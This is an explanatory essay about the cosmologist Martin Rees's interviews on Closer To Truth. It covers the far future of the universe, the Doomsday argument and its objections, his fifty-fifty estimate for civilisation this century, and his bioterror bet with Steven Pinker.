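# Martin Rees on Closer to Truth: humanity's long-term future

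## The programme, the guest and the recorded interviews

Closer To Truth is an American public television series and online video archive in which Robert Lawrence Kuhn interviews scientists, philosophers and theologians about the universe, the mind and religion. Martin Rees, a British cosmologist who was Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025, has appeared on it many times since 2008. Most of his appearances are about the size, origin and laws of the universe. A smaller number are about the future: what will happen to stars and galaxies over very long periods, whether civilisation will survive the technologies it is developing, and what kinds of mind might come after ours.

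Rees treats these as parts of one subject. Metacast's *Life's Future in the Cosmos* (2010) summarises a 2010 talk in which he discussed the possibility that the success of life in the universe depends on human success on Earth. He gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving this century intact, and he thought we might not even be halfway through evolution. If both beliefs are right, the losses from a disaster in the next few decades could extend far beyond the lives of the people then alive.

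### The series and its host

Kuhn recorded the first season in 1999 and public stations broadcast it in 2000, according to Closer To Truth's *Meet the Team*. He writes and hosts the series, and the Kuhn Foundation, which he set up with his own money, pays for part of it. He has a doctorate in anatomy and neuroscience from the University of California, Los Angeles, and a management degree from MIT. He has also worked as an investment banker and has advised the Chinese government for more than 35 years. His recent scholarly work is on consciousness. His long 2024 paper classifies theories of consciousness, and a website that extends the paper covers more than 500 of them.

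In the early seasons, broadcast in 2000 and 2003, Kuhn talked with several guests at once. One of these roundtables, "Will This Universe Ever End?", included the physicist Leon Lederman and the cosmologist Andrei Linde. The series took its present form in 2008, with Peter Getzels as producer and director. Kuhn began travelling to his guests and filming them one at a time, in locations that Closer To Truth lists as laboratories, libraries, gardens and sanctuaries. Getzels's company made the programme until 2026. More than 200 public stations carry it weekly, and the archive holds over 5,000 videos with more than 500 contributors.

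Rees's interviews reach viewers in three formats, and the format largely decides how much of an argument he can give.

The edited episode is the television programme itself. Kuhn puts a question to several guests in turn, usually four to six, and narrates between them. An episode lasts about 27 minutes, so five guests would have on average at most about five minutes each, enough to state a position and perhaps one reason for it.

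Closer To Truth also publishes clips on its website in which a single guest speaks without interruption from the others. It groups these clips by question into playlists called topic series. "What Happens in the Far Far Future?" has five videos totalling 42 minutes, and "What is the Doomsday Argument?" has five totalling just over 50, so the clips in these two series average eight to ten minutes. (The Doomsday argument is a statistical argument that our place in the sequence of all humans makes an early end to humanity more likely than we would otherwise think.)

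Closer to Truth also publishes long conversations with a single guest, most of which are labelled "CTT Chats" on its site. They run from about forty minutes to over an hour. Rees has recorded at least two, and they give him by far the most time to speak. They range widely, covering telescopes and black holes as well as the future of humanity.

### Rees's career and his interest in the future

Rees studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, and completed his doctorate there under the cosmologist Dennis Sciama in 1967. According to *Martin Rees*, his page in the Closer To Truth archive, he has written more than 500 research papers, including important work on the cosmic microwave background (the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe) and on how galaxies form and cluster.

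His work on quasars is the most relevant here. A quasar is an extremely bright galactic centre, and Rees was one of the first to propose that enormous black holes power them. He also studied how quasars are distributed. Light from distant objects set out long ago, so counting quasars at different distances shows how many there were at different times. The counts did not fit the steady state theory, then a rival to the Big Bang, which required the universe to look much the same at every time. A universe that was different in the past can be expected to be different in the future too, and cosmologists can try to work out how.

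In an interview for the website Edge, *In the Matrix*, Rees said that the universe is 4% atoms, about 25% dark matter and 71% dark energy. He said this settled a question he had wondered about for his whole 35 years in the field. Any forecast of the far future depends on how dark energy behaves, because it speeds up the universe's expansion.

Rees directed the Institute of Astronomy in Cambridge, was president of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010, and was Master of Trinity College from 2004 to 2012. He has sat in the House of Lords since 2005 without belonging to a party. Throughout this time he has also written and broadcast for general audiences. He told Chris Smith, in The Naked Scientists' *Life elsewhere in the universe?*, that he would find his work less satisfying if he could discuss it only with a few fellow specialists.

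The archive page still describes Rees as Astronomer Royal "since 1995", which is out of date. The British government announced in *Astronomer Royal* (2025), a press release of 30 July, that the King had approved Michele Dougherty as the next holder of the title, following Rees's retirement. Dougherty is a space physicist at Imperial College London who led the magnetometer team on the Cassini mission to Saturn.

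Two of Rees's books matter most for his view of the future. The first came out in 2003, as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. Both titles appear on his archive page, but they are the same book. In it Rees argues that modern technology puts humanity in much greater danger than most people realise, and that the twenty-first century may decide what becomes of us. Gilster (2005), in *Thoughts on Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, quotes Rees as "really annoyed" about the American title, which he took as one more sign of a demand for instant gratification. His complaint has some substance, because his estimate covers a century and the word "hour" suggests a prophecy.

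The second book, *On the Future* (2018), returns to nuclear war, climate change, biotechnology and artificial intelligence, and looks further ahead to the settlement of space. The Perimeter Institute (2019), a physics research centre in Canada, announced a lecture by Rees on the book's themes. According to the announcement, one theme is that humans will be poorly adapted to habitats beyond Earth, and that those who go there will use genetic and cyborg technology to turn themselves into a "post-human" species.

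In the sense relevant to Rees's wider argument, a post-human is a descendant or creation of humans, biological or machine, that has changed so much that it no longer counts as human. An inorganic intelligence is a mind that runs on electronic or other non-biological hardware. The two ideas overlap, but a genetically altered settler on Mars could be post-human and still made of flesh, and a machine built by aliens would be inorganic without having human ancestry. Rees applies the idea of inorganic intelligence to both humanity's descendants and alien life. In a talk for Serious Science about the search for extraterrestrial life, he takes Earth as a guide and supposes that organic life like ours will be superseded.

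Between the two books, in 2012, Rees helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. His co-founders were the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later became an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The centre focuses mainly on existential risks from present or future technology. Rees often speaks more broadly of global catastrophes, which include disasters that would kill a great many people but leave survivors able to rebuild. People sometimes miss this difference and report his even odds that civilisation gets through the century intact as even odds of extinction.

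### The recordings

Rees is a guest in at least thirteen of the edited episodes since 2008. Three of them bear directly on the future.

"What is the Far Far Future of the Universe?" comes from season 5. Closer To Truth lists its other guests as Wendy Freedman, Abraham Loeb, Alexander Vilenkin and Robert Russell. Kuhn's theme is that events billions or trillions of years away have some meaning for us now. In season 9, Rees joined the radio astronomer Frank Drake and three others for "What Would Alien Intelligences Mean?", which is about what the existence of intelligent aliens would imply about purpose in the universe. The season 16 episode, "What is the Doomsday Argument?", features Rees and three people closely associated with that argument: the philosopher John Leslie, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Leslie also collaborated with Kuhn on a book, *The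 Mystery of Existence*.

Closer To Truth's own site confirms two single-guest clips on these questions, both with the page title *Martin Rees*. One belongs to the topic series "What Happens in the Far Far Future?" and the other to the series on the Doomsday argument.

The lengths of these clips come from the entries for *What happens in the far far future?* and *Will the universe ever end?* in a third-party video index. The index mixes Closer To Truth's videos with other producers' videos, so it is weaker evidence than the programme's own pages. With that warning, the table includes two more clips that the index lists under Rees's name. The word "index" marks information from this source.

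| Title | Format | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the Far Far Future of the Universe? | Edited episode, season 5, episode 4 | 26:46 | Podcast re-release 25 September 2024 |
| What Would Alien Intelligences Mean? | Edited episode, season 9, episode 4 | About 27 minutes | Not known |
| What is the Doomsday Argument? | Edited episode, season 16, episode 2 | 26:47 | Not known |
| Rees in "What Happens in the Far Far Future?" | Clip in a topic series | 8:57 (index) | Not known |
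| Rees in "What is the Doomsday Argument?" | Clip in a topic series | 3:42 (index) | Not known |
| Rees, "Will the Universe Ever End?" | Single-guest clip (index) | 6:11 (index) | Not known |
| Rees, "What Would Intelligent Aliens Mean?" | Single-guest clip (index) | 7:43 (index) | Not known |
| Martin Rees on the Future of Cosmology | Long conversation, live | 1:07:10 (index) | Not known; perhaps about 2020 |
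| Martin Rees on Cosmology and Existential Risk | Long conversation | 43 minutes | Podcast release 3 January 2024 |

If the index is right, Rees's clip on the Doomsday argument runs under four minutes, much shorter than the average for its series. That leaves little time to state a contested piece of probability theory and answer it.

A podcast date can be the date of a re-release. Closer To Truth re-released the season 5 episode as *What is the Far Future of the Universe?* (2024), dropping one "Far" from the title. The interviews in it are many years older, so they don't show what Rees thought in 2024, which matters most on a fast-moving subject such as artificial intelligence.

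The two long conversations offer better clues to their dates. The podcast release, Closer To Truth's *Martin Rees on Cosmology and Existential Risk* (2024), gives the latest possible date for that recording. The description of the video of the same title mentions images and data from the James Webb Space Telescope, which published its first full set of images in July 2022, so the conversation was recorded within a period of about eighteen months. The description also lists the dangers Rees discusses: pandemics, biotechnology, climate change, nuclear war and AI, along with "long-tail" risks such as an asteroid impact.

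There is less evidence for when the live conversation was recorded. The description of Closer To Truth's *Martin Rees on the Future of Cosmology* mentions discoveries that might come in ten, twenty "or even 30 years at mid-century". Mid-century was thirty years away in about 2020, so that is a reasonable guess for the recording date, but only a guess. Kuhn asks about the subject of Rees's books more directly here than in the other conversations. He asks about the categories of human destruction, the odds of each, and the far future of life and sentience in the cosmos.

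The season 2 episode "What's the Far Future of Intelligence in the Universe?" does not belong in the table, although its title matches Rees's interests. Closer To Truth's podcast listing names Freeman Dyson, Lawrence Krauss, Raymond Kurzweil, Frank Tipler, Robin Collins and Paul Davies as the guests, but not Rees. Closer To Truth also has a newer programme, *What Would Alien Life & Intelligences Mean?*, that is easy to confuse with the season 9 episode.

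The descriptions of Rees's recordings mostly list the questions and the guests' names, and rarely report his answers. His books, lectures and transcribed interviews cover the same subjects and are better evidence for the steps of his reasoning, though an argument he makes in a book is not proof that he made it in a particular clip.

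## Cosmic time and the Doomsday argument

The immense length of the past is now common knowledge, but Rees argues in *Deep Time And The Far Future* that far fewer people grasp how much time lies ahead. Life on Earth has been evolving for a little over 4 billion years. The Sun is 4.5 billion years old and has fuel for about 6 billion more. It will then flare up, engulf the inner planets and vaporise anything still living on Earth. The universe, about 13.7 billion years old, will keep expanding after that, perhaps for ever, becoming colder and emptier. Rees calls this the best long-range forecast cosmologists can offer, but adds that few of them would bet with confidence on anything beyond a few tens of billions of years.

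These figures are the basis for his view that humans are not the culmination of evolution and may not even be at its halfway stage, since 4 billion years is less than half of 10 billion. He also reasons that change could speed up. Darwinian selection takes about a million years to produce a new species, but genetic modification and machine intelligence could change our descendants much faster. Changes greater than those that led from single cells to us might therefore take only a small part of the remaining time.

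This argument concerns how much time is available and gives no assurance that anyone will be around to use it. It is also weaker for Earth alone. The Sun brightens by roughly a tenth every billion years, and on standard estimates Earth will become too hot for complex life long before the Sun runs out of fuel, perhaps within one or two billion years. If life never leaves this planet, it may already be well past halfway. Rees's conclusion depends on descendants who can live elsewhere or do without Earth's climate.

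The long future is also why Rees cares so much about the present. He told Powell, in *Crunch Time for the Human Race*, that if we "screw up too badly" this century, we would foreclose possibilities in the very far future.

### How the universe could end

Closer To Truth has programmes on several possible endings of the universe. Rees's season 5 episode is about a universe in which everything flies apart and eventually evaporates. The season 13 episode "Will the Universe Ever End?" covers the Big Crunch, in which the universe collapses, and the Big Rip, in which expansion tears everything apart. Which of these happens depends mainly on dark energy.

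Matter thins out as space expands. If all distances double, the density of matter falls to an eighth. In the simplest model, dark energy is a property of space itself, so its density stays the same. As matter thins, its gravity slows the expansion less, until dark energy dominates and the expansion accelerates for ever. All but the nearest galaxies recede out of sight, and the stars eventually burn out.

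Cosmologists describe other possibilities with a number, w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If w is constant and a is the scale of the universe, the density of dark energy is proportional to a^(−3(1 + w)). When w is −1, the exponent is zero and the density never changes. When w is greater than −1, dark energy thins out as the universe expands. When w is less than −1, the density grows, and if this continued, the repulsion would pull apart clusters of galaxies, then galaxies, planetary systems and finally atoms within a finite time, an outcome called the Big Rip.

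For the universe's expansion to reverse in a Big Crunch, dark energy would have to become negative, so that it added to the pull of gravity. In a spatially flat universe, as ours appears to be, expansion continues as long as the total energy density is positive. If dark energy only faded to zero, the universe would keep expanding, but ever more slowly.

Most cosmologists have assumed that dark energy is constant. The main challenge to this assumption comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that an analysis of DESI's first three years of data, presented in March 2025, suggested that the universe's expansion is still accelerating but that the acceleration is dwindling. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she was "very convinced"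 by the result. The DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but George Efstathiou, a Cambridge cosmologist, said he was even more confident that their interpretation was wrong.

Efstathiou's remark is less odd than it sounds, because the chance of a fluke accounts for random variation in the data but not for undetected measurement errors. Such errors matter here because, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), the signal came from combining DESI's map with other datasets, and a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy.

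Some of the other evidence comes from type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarf stars. Astronomers can estimate their true brightness and work out their distance from how faint they appear. In 2025 a team at Yonsei University in Seoul re-analysed supernova data and suggested that the expansion was not accelerating. In June, Physics World's *Cosmic crisis averted as supernovae put dark energy back on track* (2026) reported a new study that confirmed the acceleration, and in August Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) reached the same conclusion. But the case for changing dark energy then grew again. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, described a catalogue that points to dark energy changing over time. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results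 of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, do not quite fit the leading theory either.

So the acceleration looks secure, but whether dark energy is constant is an open question. Schilling describes a Big Crunch as a remote possibility. Rees was sensible to hedge with "perhaps for ever". His claim about the halfway stage depends only on the Sun's remaining 6 billion years, which these measurements do not affect.

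### Reasoning from our position as observers

In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees (2017) argues that space almost certainly extends far past the horizon of what we can see, and that our Big Bang may be one of many. Several theories of fundamental physics allow empty space to have many different states, each with its own physical laws. If these all exist somewhere, most universes would have no stars, chemistry or life, and we would have to be in one of the exceptions. This would explain why our laws seem to suit us without anyone having chosen them. Asked whether he would bet his goldfish, his dog or his life on the multiverse, Rees said he was "nearly at the dog level". The cosmologist Andrei Linde would almost have bet his life, and the physicist Steven Weinberg offered to bet Rees's dog and Linde's life. Rees takes the multiverse seriously but expects that establishing it will take another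 fifty years.

In the multiverse argument, our being observers explains why our surroundings are unusual. The Doomsday argument starts from the assumption that we are typical observers. The physicist Brandon Carter devised it in the early 1980s, John Leslie developed it, and J. Richard Gott independently found a different version.

### Gott's version

Gott's argument needs only a length of time. Suppose that something lasts for a total time T, and that you come across it at a random moment. There is a 95% chance that you have missed both the first 2.5% and the last 2.5% of its life. At the start of the middle stretch, 2.5% of the life is over and 97.5% remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of the stretch the proportions are reversed. This gives, with 95% confidence:

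past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) gives Gott's result that if humans have existed for 200,000 years, they have between about 5,100 and 7.8 million years left.

These numbers are not very alarming. On the same assumptions, the chance that something ends within the next x years is x ÷ (x + its current age in years), so the chance of human extinction in the next century is about 1 in 2,000. Rees is far more pessimistic, even allowing for the difference between a collapse and an extinction. He gives civilisation even odds of surviving this century intact.

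The rule also leaves out everything we know about the thing it is applied to. *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles* (2004), a blog post about Rees's book, uses the example of human lifespans. This kind of reasoning gives a central estimate that the future will be as long as the past, so a two-year-old should expect to die at 4 and a ninety-year-old at 180. We know better because we have records of how long people live. We have no such records for intelligent species, which makes Gott's rule more tempting for humanity but no more reliable.

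The result also changes if we count people instead of years. PBS's *The Doomsday Argument* estimates that around 100 billion humans have lived so far. Gott's formula then gives a range of 2.6 billion to 3.9 trillion more births, which would take between 20 years and 30,000 years at roughly 130 million births a year. The lower limit falls from 5,000 years to 20 years only because the population has grown, so a recent year contains many more births than an ancient one.

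### The Carter–Leslie version

Carter and Leslie count people from the start of humanity and combine this count with other evidence about the risks. Rees explains the idea in *Our Final Century* with two urns, the first holding tickets numbered 1 to 10 and the second 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random, draw a ticket, and get number 6. The chance of drawing that ticket is 1 in 10 from the first urn and 1 in 1,000 from the second, so the odds are 100 to 1 that you picked the first.

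For humanity, the ticket is your birth rank, your place in the sequence of everyone who will ever be born. Olum compares two possible totals, 200 billion people and 200 trillion. Suppose you think, from all the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and so on, that the smaller total has only a 1% chance of being right. Your rank is about 100 billion. If you could equally well have had any rank, the chance of having this one is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. It is a thousand times more likely on the first. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the evidence:

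0.01 × 1,000 ÷ (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.91

The probability of the smaller total rises from 1% to about 91%. A prior of 0.1% would rise to about 50%. The exact rank makes no difference as long as it is possible on both hypotheses, so Olum's figure of 60 billion gives the same result.

Even the "short" history in this example, with a total of 200 billion births, leaves room for another 100 billion, enough for more than seven centuries at the present rate. The calculation raises the probability of whichever small total we put into it, but doesn't determine which one we should use.

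### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that nobody picked us at random from all past, present and future people. We are considering our own birth rank only because we happen to be alive. Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* answers this with a thought experiment. A hundred people sit in a hundred cubicles, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. If you are one of these people and know nothing else, it seems right to be 90% confident that your cubicle is blue, even though you weren't assigned to it by lottery. Bostrom calls the principle behind this the self-sampling assumption, which says that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, known as the reference class.

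The Doomsday argument depends on which observers are counted, which is especially awkward for Rees because he expects post-humans to follow us. If only *Homo sapiens* counts, the human sequence could end because our descendants had changed into something else, so the argument would not be evidence of a catastrophe. If post-humans also count, a long post-human future would contain so many observers that we would be extremely early among them, and the argument would weigh heavily against the future Rees describes.

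Bostrom thinks this dependence on the reference class means the argument is not scientifically objective. Mogensen replies in *Doomsday rings twice* that all reasoning from frequencies requires a choice of class, so the objection would count against far too much other reasoning. I think this only partly answers the objection, because an insurer can check its choice of driver classes against next year's accidents, but nobody can run a similar check on the class of all observers.

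The most damaging objection concerns people who might never have existed. Olum illustrates it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would start at even odds and, on seeing the room number, become 99% confident of heads. Olum would start 99% confident of tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people who could ask the question. On seeing the room number, he would return to even odds.

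Olum uses the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they predict. In the earlier example, it multiplies the odds of the larger total by a thousand before we consider our rank. Considering our rank then divides those odds by a thousand, so the two steps cancel and the smaller total keeps its original 1%.

Greenberg (1999), in the London Review of Books, reached a similar conclusion with a different urn. It holds either all 100 balls numbered 1 to 100 or any ten of them. Drawing ball 3 is not evidence for the smaller number, because if the urn held only ten balls, ball 3 might not have been among them. The Doomsday argument works only if you were certain to exist whether history is short or long, and it is hard to see what would justify that assumption.

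The self-indication assumption also has a consequence that few people find acceptable. Bostrom imagines a philosopher who hears that physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times more observers than the other. The philosopher could use the assumption to declare that theory almost certainly true and tell the physicists not to bother with the experiment.

Rejecting the rule leads to results that are at least as strange. In a case that Olum takes from Bostrom, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and we decide to colonise space on a huge scale if it does. An explosion would then mean that we live very early in human history, so Doomsday reasoning makes it improbable. Our plan would seem to protect us from a supernova, even if the star had already exploded and its light had not yet reached us.

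According to Olum, Bostrom accepts that the Doomsday shift disappears if there are many other civilisations, some short-lived and some long-lived, because most observers would then live in the long-lived ones. A large enough multiverse would presumably contain such civilisations. Rees is fairly confident that a multiverse exists, so he has a reason to discount the Doomsday argument, provided that aliens belong in the reference class.

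### What Rees and the other guests conclude

Closer To Truth gives no summary of Rees's clip, but he discusses the Doomsday argument in *Our Final Century*. He writes that it reminded him of George Orwell's remark that only an intellectual could believe something so foolish. He is suspicious of the argument but does not refute it. He adds that "pinpointing an explicit flaw is not a trivial exercise", and that it is worth attempting because nobody welcomes another reason to think humanity's days are numbered. His warnings about the century rest on particular technologies, so they would stand even if the Doomsday argument failed completely.

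Leslie has defended the argument most persistently of the four guests in the episode, yet his overall forecast is fairly hopeful. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) quotes him as putting humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps 70%. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he accepts that the argument is weaker if the world is indeterministic, since there may then be no settled fact yet about how many people will live. He thinks the argument should still raise our estimate of the danger.

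Gott trusts the statistics more directly, but his version gives a range so wide that it is compatible with almost any view of the coming century. Bostrom has done the most to make the reasoning precise, but he rejects the conclusion. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, he calls Gott's version incorrect and finds Leslie's inadequate too. Rees's conclusion is closest to Bostrom's, though he does not explain where the argument goes wrong.

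Mogensen's newer version of the argument bears more directly on Rees because it starts from importance instead of birth rank. Rees believes that people alive this century have unusual power over everything that follows. If that is true and trillions of people come after us, we are among a tiny fraction of the most important people who will ever live. If humanity dies out soon, our position is much less remarkable. Comparing totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion people, Mogensen calculates that a 5% prior for the smaller total rises to about 98%.

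Mogensen agrees that the original argument fails. Exactly one person occupies your place and time whichever total is right, so your rank gives you no new evidence. He argues that importance is still evidence. This is disputable, because the same number of important people exist on both hypotheses, and a simple use of Olum's rule would cancel this shift in probability too. Mogensen avoids the conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future. Rees could not easily do the same, because his case for the importance of this century depends on our having that influence.

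## Technological dangers in this century

Rees does not worry equally about all the dangers that Closer To Truth lists for his conversation on existential risk, which range from pandemics and AI to asteroid impact. In other interviews, he asks whether human activity is making a danger more likely, and whether causing the harm takes billions of people or only a few.

Rees worries least about asteroids. In January 2020 he told the physicist Sean Carroll, host of the *Mindscape* podcast, that they are the one risk we can quantify fairly accurately, and that an impact is no more likely now than in prehistoric times. Climate change is getting worse, and billions of people cause it together. Rees fears that such collective pressures could push the environment past tipping points, as he says in Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, an interview about his 2018 book. He puts biotechnology, computer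 networks and AI in a separate class because a small group or even one person could misuse them and cause a catastrophe.

Nuclear war fits neither class neatly, since it would normally take a government to start one. Rees told Carroll that Europeans probably faced about a one-in-three risk of nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. He would not have accepted that risk even if the alternative had been a Soviet takeover of the whole continent. He thinks the chance of a regional nuclear conflict is now probably higher than ever, and he fears cyberattacks on the systems that control the weapons. But when he looked ahead ten years, his main concern was the misuse of biotechnology and computer networks.

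### How a few people could harm everyone

Rees argues that building a nuclear weapon takes large, conspicuous facilities that inspectors can find, while many universities and companies already have the equipment to alter a virus. He and Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, give examples in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021). In 2011 a Dutch group and an American group showed that it was surprisingly easy to make a strain of bird flu more virulent and more transmissible. The US government stopped funding such "gain-of-function" experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. In 2007 an accidental leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Rees calls the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen "bioerror" and the deliberate release "bioterror".

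These examples are better evidence of the danger from error than of the danger from a lone attacker. Expert teams carried out the flu experiments, and GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concludes that technical barriers currently make an attack by a lone individual very unlikely.

Rees argues that harm now spreads further than it used to. He pointed out to Carroll that none of the collapsed civilisations in Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* took the rest of the world with it. Ours might, because air travel, supply chains and telecommunications connect every region. He also thinks modern societies are more fragile. When the Black Death killed half the people in many medieval towns, the survivors carried on. Today, he said, social order would break down once the sick overwhelmed the hospitals, and a cyberattack that cut off electricity on the American East Coast would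 bring anarchy within a few days.

Covid-19 soon provided evidence against the prediction about hospitals. Patients overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy in 2020 and in Delhi in 2021, with terrible results, but social order held. Global connections also helped scientists share data and develop vaccines within a year. Rees made a good point in 2022 when he asked the journalist Harry Lambert to suppose that the internet had failed during the pandemic. It kept working, so the pandemic is little evidence of what would happen if the networks collapsed.

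The argument also assumes that nobody can enforce rules everywhere. Rees told Tucker (2019) in *Observer* that the International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor nuclear activities, but that governments have had little success enforcing drug or tax laws globally. He expects rules on biotechnology and computer networks to be similarly hard to enforce. In Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), he says he worries that "whatever can be done will be done somewhere by someone".

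The comparison with drugs seems too pessimistic. Drug laws fail largely because millions of people want to buy drugs and others can make a living selling them, whereas almost nobody wants a pandemic. Rees can reply that stopping 99% of the drug trade would be a triumph, but a rule that stops 99% of biological disasters may still let through a catastrophic one. His argument therefore depends on how many people could cause a global disaster and how likely each is to do it.

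### Even odds for civilisation

In *Our Final Century*, Rees writes that he thinks the odds are "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth ..." (quoted in Yetman, 2026, *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving The 21st Century*).

The estimate is therefore about civilisation, not the species, but a podcast summary published by CSER, the Cambridge centre that Rees helped to found, gives it as a 50% chance that humans survive past 2100. The mistake is easy to make because the book's British subtitle, as given in Tickell (2003), *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, is "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". Rees's own title ended with a question mark, but he says in a lecture published by the New Statesman (2014) that his publisher deleted it.

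Rees corrected the misreading in Vision's *Our Fragile Future*. He meant a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. This forecast is less precise than it looks, because a civilisation could suffer such a setback and still survive in some form. He later told Carroll that he would rather avoid the word "existential", and that "extreme" or "catastrophic" would better describe the risks his centre studies.

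Even odds over the 97 years from 2003 to 2100 amount to a fairly small risk each year. If the yearly risk p is constant, then:

(1 − p)^97 = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.0071

Rees's forecast works out at about 0.7% a year. A one-in-three risk spread over 40 years of Cold War is about 1% a year, so his forecast is no more alarming than his view of the recent past. At 0.7% a year, civilisation had about an 85% chance of getting from 2003 to 2026 without the disaster, compared with 100% if there were no risk. The years since the book came out are only weak evidence against him.

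Rees accepts that nobody can properly quantify the probability of something that has never happened, so his figure is a judgement. But a simple model shows how his premises could lead to a number of this size. The numbers in it are the writer's own, not Rees's. Suppose that 1,000 people are capable of causing a global disaster, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so within 97 years is:

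1 − (1 − 0.00001)^(1,000 × 97) ≈ 0.62

The total risk is about 62%, even though each person has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster over the whole period.

The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows. If each person's yearly chance is 1 in a million, the total falls to about 9%. The model also assumes that people act independently, that their number stays the same, and that nobody gets better at stopping them. In reality, knowledge, vaccines and methods of detection all spread. One attack might inspire others, or frighten governments into preventing them. The yearly risk is also unlikely to be constant. Rees told the podcast Keen On America that a catastrophe may be more likely in the coming decade or two than at any time before.

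Rees thinks the death of everyone would be much worse than the death of 90% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing, but he finds it hard to imagine what could cause it. One of the few candidates is a particle accelerator experiment. Some physicists have speculated that collisions in an accelerator might create "strangelets", which could gradually consume the Earth. Rees doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that a physicist who puts the risk at one in a billion must be just as confident in the theory behind that number. If the theory has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and disaster would follow in one in a hundred of those cases, that alone makes the risk ten times the physicist's figure. Rees would still run the experiment, because it might also have a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, such as solving the world's energy problems.

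### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees bet publicly on part of his argument. On Long Bets, a website for wagers about the future, he predicted that bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by 31 December 2020. South China Morning Post's *Doomsday prophet places bet against odds* reports that he originally staked $1,000 and quotes him as saying "I hope I lose". Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* adds that casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but would exclude indirect deaths.

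Pinker accepted that pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme ones are unlikely but not astronomically unlikely. But he argued that people overrate such dangers, partly because pessimists seem serious and optimists seem naive. Past bioterrorism had killed very few people; the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five. To estimate the threat, Pinker said, we have to multiply the small number of people who want senseless destruction by the fraction of them who also have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen.

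This objection is strong because it casts doubt on the number of capable attackers. The science writer Matt Ridley quotes Rees's original justification for the bet, that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. If a million people could do so, and each had the 1 in 100,000 yearly chance used above, we should expect about ten catastrophes a year. Either far fewer people had the ability, or those who had it were much less likely to cause a disaster.

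Rees agrees with Pinker that life has improved for most people, but he thinks a long run of good years can make us complacent. In financial markets, a crash can wipe out years of gradual gains. He thinks the same is true of pandemics, where rare, extreme events account for most of the risk.

The bet's terms excluded natural pandemics, so when Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, the outcome depended on where the virus had come from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed to wait because they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies had stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not.

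None of them had done so when Ridley wrote about the bet in December 2024, so Pinker won by that test. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker says that he and Rees took the criterion from the forecasting site Metaculus, and he accepts that winning does not settle the scientific question. Both men had come to favour a laboratory leak, which would have made Rees the winner. Rees told Ridley, who also favours that explanation, that the odds had tilted towards it, and Pinker put its probability at 0.6.

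A later scientific assessment, however, found that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin for COVID. In the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group summarise this assessment, their report of June 2025.

We would learn little about Rees's even odds from knowing whether the virus leaked from a laboratory, because a million casualties is far short of the collapse of civilisation. If it did leak, he was right that one accident can harm the whole world, but the world's recovery would still count against his view that societies break down easily.

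### Where Rees ranks AI

Rees already included AI among the threats in *Our Final Century*, but he has rarely put it first. In May 2017, in *Curtains For Us All?*, he approved of AI developers who were thinking early about regulation, including how to keep programs from getting loose in the Internet of Things. In January 2020 Carroll asked him about a powerful AI that did not share our values. Rees replied that he saw no difference in principle between this and the misuse of any other technology, and that he did not worry so much about it.

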